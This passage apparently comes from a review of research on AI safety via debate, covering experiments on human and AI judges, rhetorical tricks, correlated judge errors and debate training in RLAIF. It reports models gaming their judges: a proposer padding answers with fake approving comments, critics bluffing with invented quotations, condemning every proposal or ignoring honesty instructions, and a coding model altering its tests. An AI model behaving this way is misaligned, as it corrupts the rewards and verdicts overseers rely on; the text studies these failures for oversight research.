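| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
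| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain after debate and the large loss for Gemma, a small open model, are significant at the 5% level. Claude Sonnet 4's loss falls just short of significance. Sonnet's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041), so the problem may lie in how it handles arguments generally.

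These models already knew most of the answers, so to get more judges who started out wrong, Carro and colleagues told some copies to hold a true general belief and others a false one. After debates, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one, but neither change was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.25% to 60.1% (p < .001). The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to revise that viewpoint for good reasons, and they acknowledge that some results may reflect how the models handled this conflict.

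They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges knew little about mirror-image molecules, while the AI judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts. If that is right, the human judges' gains again largely reflect an information gap, even though the debaters had no text hidden from the judges.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested reasoning more directly, with judges that could see the whole problem and a proposed solution. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is fairer than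 the usual baseline because the consultant never has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The larger of two pairs of Qwen models also gained 14.0 points, though a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain to 7.3. The smaller Qwen pair and a pair of OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no significant change. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model that produced it.

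According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 31%, compared with 82% after consultancy, and otherwise tended to summarise the critic's opinion. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

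Their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, weakens the second condition. It adds mathematics problems and reports what happens when the critic is wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must come from problem difficulty, since critics get the harder problems wrong. But the researchers conclude that much of the time, judges were probably just deferring to a better critic without checking its claims. The earlier checking rates could not reveal this because they covered only verdicts that turned out to be correct.

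The mathematics results also show that debate's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, with no arguments. Consultancy lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged.

A researcher who had worked on earlier zero-sum debates objected that the format "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and resembled an ordinary grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial, since the critic could side with the proposer, and said they hoped to train models in both this format and the zero-sum one. Rebuttals also made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not they saw anything beyond the critic's first statement. The experiments are therefore good evidence for asking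 a capable critic to check an answer, but provide little evidence about whether honest debaters can beat skilled liars.

### Deliberate rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion more directly, using four detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found suspicious. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to repeat an early impression, add length, use jargon or commit logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

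The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer version also added a supporting reason, so some of the shift may have been a sensible response to that reason.

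The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the trick and none away from it. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only tricks that had already swayed an AI judge. But the tricks were generic, and a debater that knew its judge could probably do better. Only one side in each debate used a trick, and it could be the honest one. If both sides used tricks, the effects might partly cancel out. The study shows that style can change a verdict, which is a problem for any training signal, but it does not show that style helps dishonest debaters more than honest ones.

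People who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Training judges to spot tricks might therefore help. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier to judge.

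### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If instead every judge is misled by the same 40% of questions and gets them wrong, a majority of 101 is still right only 60% of the time. Similarly, if each rating contains a shared error and an independent error, averaging n ratings divides the variance of the independent error by n but leaves the shared error unchanged. A debater can also partly control which questions the judge has to settle, and it gains by steering towards the misleading ones.

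Arguments can also share errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, three experiments that rely on the same faulty instrument should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

Carro and colleagues tested panels as a remedy by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes and weighting their votes by confidence. Panel accuracy rose from 45.83% before the debate to 65.28% afterwards (p = .028). Single judges in the experiments these people came from had reached between 54% and 63% after reading a debate, so voting improved accuracy modestly. Letting people discuss the debate raised their confidence without making them more accurate.

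The danger of shared errors is clearer in panels of AI judges. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. But in panels of seven that mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.26% to 64.29% (p = .006). The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped.

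Errors that people share also threaten the safety case sketch from UK AISI, which assumes good human input.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving replies by weakening the assumption that human judgments are sound. He assumes only that they are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, without anyone knowing which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob may replace the human judgments on up to that fraction of questions with any answers he likes. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any replacements Bob makes. If her case rests on one human judgment, Bob can replace it and she loses, even if it was correct. Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives up some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones.

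Bob would have too many choices to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate. Whenever a human judgment comes up, the copy would be asked whether Bob would overrule that judgment. Developers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it stays within the limit. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and Irving has no complete solution to this problem.

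A more serious problem is which questions the fraction covers. Irving himself points out that people might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, while trained debaters steer them towards strange questions, nearly all from that 1%. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when the important questions have no answer key. The commenter also worried that the judgments relevant to any one claim might be such a tiny share of all possible questions that Bob could overrule them all. One reply was that teams of experts with more time could check some human judgments. The other was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, an approach its proposer conceded "isn't amazing". ε would then depend on how much caution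 developers could accept, and people might still be wrong more often than it allows.

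## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Experiments with untrained debaters show how a judge handles the arguments they happen to make. Training is a harder test because it repeats the game thousands of times against the same judge and reinforces whatever wins. Suppose a judge tends to mistake a confident tone for proof, but untrained debaters use that tone in only one debate in a thousand. An experiment with those debaters would barely reveal the weakness. In training, a debater that happens to use the tone and wins will use it more often, and may end up using it in every debate.

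In judge hacking, a debater learns to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues find the results of debate training promising but consider judge hacking an open problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model against its own verdicts without a correct answer for comparison fails structurally, because those verdicts do not reliably track correctness. Debate is supposed to help by adding an opponent who gains from exposing errors.

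### Debaters with assigned sides

The first clear success came from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small open model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had adjusted to give realistic probabilities. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the training never used the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

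The two kinds of training also taught different habits. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the second change was barely significant. Under a different judge, the debaters' ranking by win rate hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges), but the consultants' ranking changed much more (0.51), apparently because they had learned what impressed one particular judge.

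Rebuttals added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing judges both sides, whereas the 2018 proposal relies on debaters exposing each other's mistakes.

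Arnesen and colleagues also assigned one debater to defend the correct answer and the other to defend the most tempting wrong one, so training could not make a debater more honest about its answer. The experiment shows that a judge can learn more from trained debaters, but it could not show that training on debates makes a model give better answers.

### A critic for the judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A proposer writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and a critic attacks it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If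 six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it did not learn from the debates. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a future system might overtake the older one supervising it.

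The researchers compared this debate with training on the judge's verdict alone, with no critic. They also trained a model directly on the true answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect reward. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.63% without the critic, 74.74% with it and 77.30% with the true answers. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

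The gain is only about two percentage points. The 45% share also depends heavily on the 77.30% figure, which comes from a single training run. If that figure were one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, the share would be 57%.

After the peak, the judge's approval kept rising without the critic while the proposer's accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy levelled off instead. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which declined steadily without the critic but stayed stable for much longer with it. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but there is no answer key for the tasks on which people want to use debate. Keeping accuracy from falling after the peak therefore matters more than the two-point difference.

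Some of the delay in judge hacking may be due to slower training rather than the critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The higher peak and the change in the proposer's behaviour are better evidence that the critic helped.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to pad its solutions with approving comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the letters left after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that the last letter always arrives straight after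 lunch and is typed first. It added assurances that the reasoning was easy to follow, and the judge agreed. The correct answer is 704, since the last letter might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon.

A good critic can refute such a solution in a few words. In a debate about the minimum of an algebraic expression, the proposer picked a value that required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real root at that value. Because the critic had found the flaw, the judge only had to check it before ruling against the proposer.

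### The critic hacks the judge too

In early runs the critic spoiled this result by writing longer and longer criticisms. It soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. The researchers then limited the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words and took away reward when it exceeded the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept the game in balance, although critics with 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

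Asking the critic to be honest did not help. In most runs, its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against the solution. This happened because of how the critic was rewarded. If it confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to that solution, it earns nothing, whereas if it casts enough doubt to win two votes, it earns 0.25. The 2018 rules allowed both debaters to give the same answer, but a critic facing a correct solution does not have that option here.

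The reward also overrode instructions in the other direction. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers convincingly, it did so at first, but with training it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer against a critic. This gives some support to the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the test is mild because training can override a prompt much more easily than it can remove a learned habit of deception.

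To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its replies to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the proposer was allowed a rebuttal, accuracy returned nearly to its level in debates with the normal judge, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference. Extra rounds may therefore matter most when the judge is weak, which is also when debaters have the most to gain from bluffing.

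In another experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to tell fairly well whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, so knowing the truth was not the main difficulty. The judge may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind. Either would be a problem for the 2018 proposal, which needs a judge whom a truthful debater can persuade.

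### Better proposals, harsher criticism

Another team reported similar training runs in 2026, but its findings about the judge were less reassuring. The debaters were copies of an open Qwen model, the judge was a much smaller Llama model, and the problems were again mathematical. The proposer became more accurate over training. In the runs with the small judge, its final accuracy under debate was between the levels reached by training on the verdict alone and training on the true answers. Each result came from a single run, and the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

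However, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first fifty training steps in debates with two turns per debater, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the proposal in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, slowed this but did not prevent it.

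Kenton and colleagues think the task partly explains why their own results differ. The Qwen model could solve most of the problems before training, and the other team had limited how long it could reason. The DeepMind model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. Word limits probably also matter, since the DeepMind critic also dominated the game without one.

### Does the critic have to be honest?

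One reply to these results is that nobody will use the critic after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that they then keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, whatever its merits. The critic "may lie", but the method still works if the proposer learns to give correct answers that survive the attack.

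This point has some merit, because a proposer learns from differences in reward, and these can persist even when the judge is wrong very often. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proposals and 50% of incorrect ones. A harsh critic might reduce these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge would then reject most correct proposals, but it would still be four times as likely to accept a correct proposal as an incorrect one, so training would still favour correct proposals. This would explain how the Qwen proposer improved while its judge deteriorated.

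The defence fails if the critic becomes too persuasive. If the critic wins every debate, no proposal earns a reward, so the proposer has nothing to learn from. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in the runs without a length limit. A developer working on problems without known answers might not know how close the critic was to winning every debate.

The usual way to stop a critic from burying the judge in text is a word limit, but this also stops the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the judge could then miss subtle mistakes in the proposer's work. Competition mathematics may hide this problem, since a decisive error there can often be explained in a sentence or two, while errors in long research arguments often take longer to explain.

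Lying as the critic may also affect the model more broadly, since the same model plays the proposer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want accurate rewards chiefly because a model rewarded for cheating in training may come to cheat more generally. For example, a coding model that alters its tests might learn that the ends justify the means. The same reasoning applies to a critic rewarded for inventing flaws, and here the critic shares a network with the proposer. Separate networks would avoid this but need twice the memory. These experiments did not measure whether the critic's dishonesty spreads. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest running full debates after training to catch misbehaviour by a deployed system, where the critic's reliability would matter directly.

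Both teams want to change the game so that it no longer rewards false criticism. The team with the Qwen debaters suggests a large penalty when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or simultaneous closing statements, so that the critic cannot save its attack for the end. But the penalty would need a judge who can recognise a spurious criticism, which these judges were failing to do. The team also concedes that each fix might only expose a subtler failure. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest different protocols or better rules for the judge.

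A third possibility is to make the critic commit to an answer. In an updated version of the 2018 game with image pixels, researchers let the critic attack the proposer's answer but required it to name its own answer, which could be the same as the proposer's, once all the evidence was out. The critic must then offer something that stands up better than what it attacked. No one has yet shown that this works for debates in words.

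### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied which parts of a debate make it effective using best-of-N selection, which takes less compute than training and leaves the model unchanged. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, and a weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the proposer always used the solution the judge rated highest out of ten, and the critic always used the most damaging of ten criticisms.

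Without a critic, stricter selection among solutions to programming problems made the chosen solution more likely to win the judge's approval but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic corrected this, but it made almost no difference whether the critic used its most damaging criticism or its first attempt. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, and optimising them had no measurable benefit. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection became stricter, so the study could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

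DeepMind's preliminary experiments led to the opposite conclusion. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn gave no better results than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N selection picks among answers that the model would have given anyway, one question at a time, whereas training can teach the model to reuse a trick that worked once. In runs on a fifth of the data, Kenton and colleagues found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. An untrained critic might cope with a few occasional tricks but fail against a proposer that used one routinely. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect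 tricks that spread between questions.

The updated pixel game suggests that a critic helps only modestly. As a lone advocate searched harder for pixels that would sway a frozen judge, accuracy fell on all six sets of images. With a critic, accuracy stayed roughly level, but it was never more than 2.9% better than when the advocate did not search at all. The critic kept the advocate from exploiting the judge but did little to extend what the judge could verify. When the researchers also trained the judge on the debates, a lone advocate did about as well as a debate.

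### An attempt to train prover-estimator debaters

For long arguments, the theory recommends splitting a claim into parts, but none of these games does this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, which does split claims. They used questions about long stories and had a stronger AI model check the final subclaims.

Training changed almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model barely changed. In one sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

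Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, and they regard the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. The general point is sound, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. Most of the work used a one-billion-parameter model that struggled to write coherent subclaims. Runs with three and eight billion parameters also failed, but those models are still small, and the largest run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The abstract describes debaters exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed during training, so it cannot have learned much about exploiting them.

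The experiment also departed from the protocol by training the estimator to match the checker's labels instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward. The debates were too shallow to contain obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the theory. They propose a better test that starts with subclaims a program can check and trains the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable. They would introduce arguments with hidden flaws only once both debaters were learning steadily.
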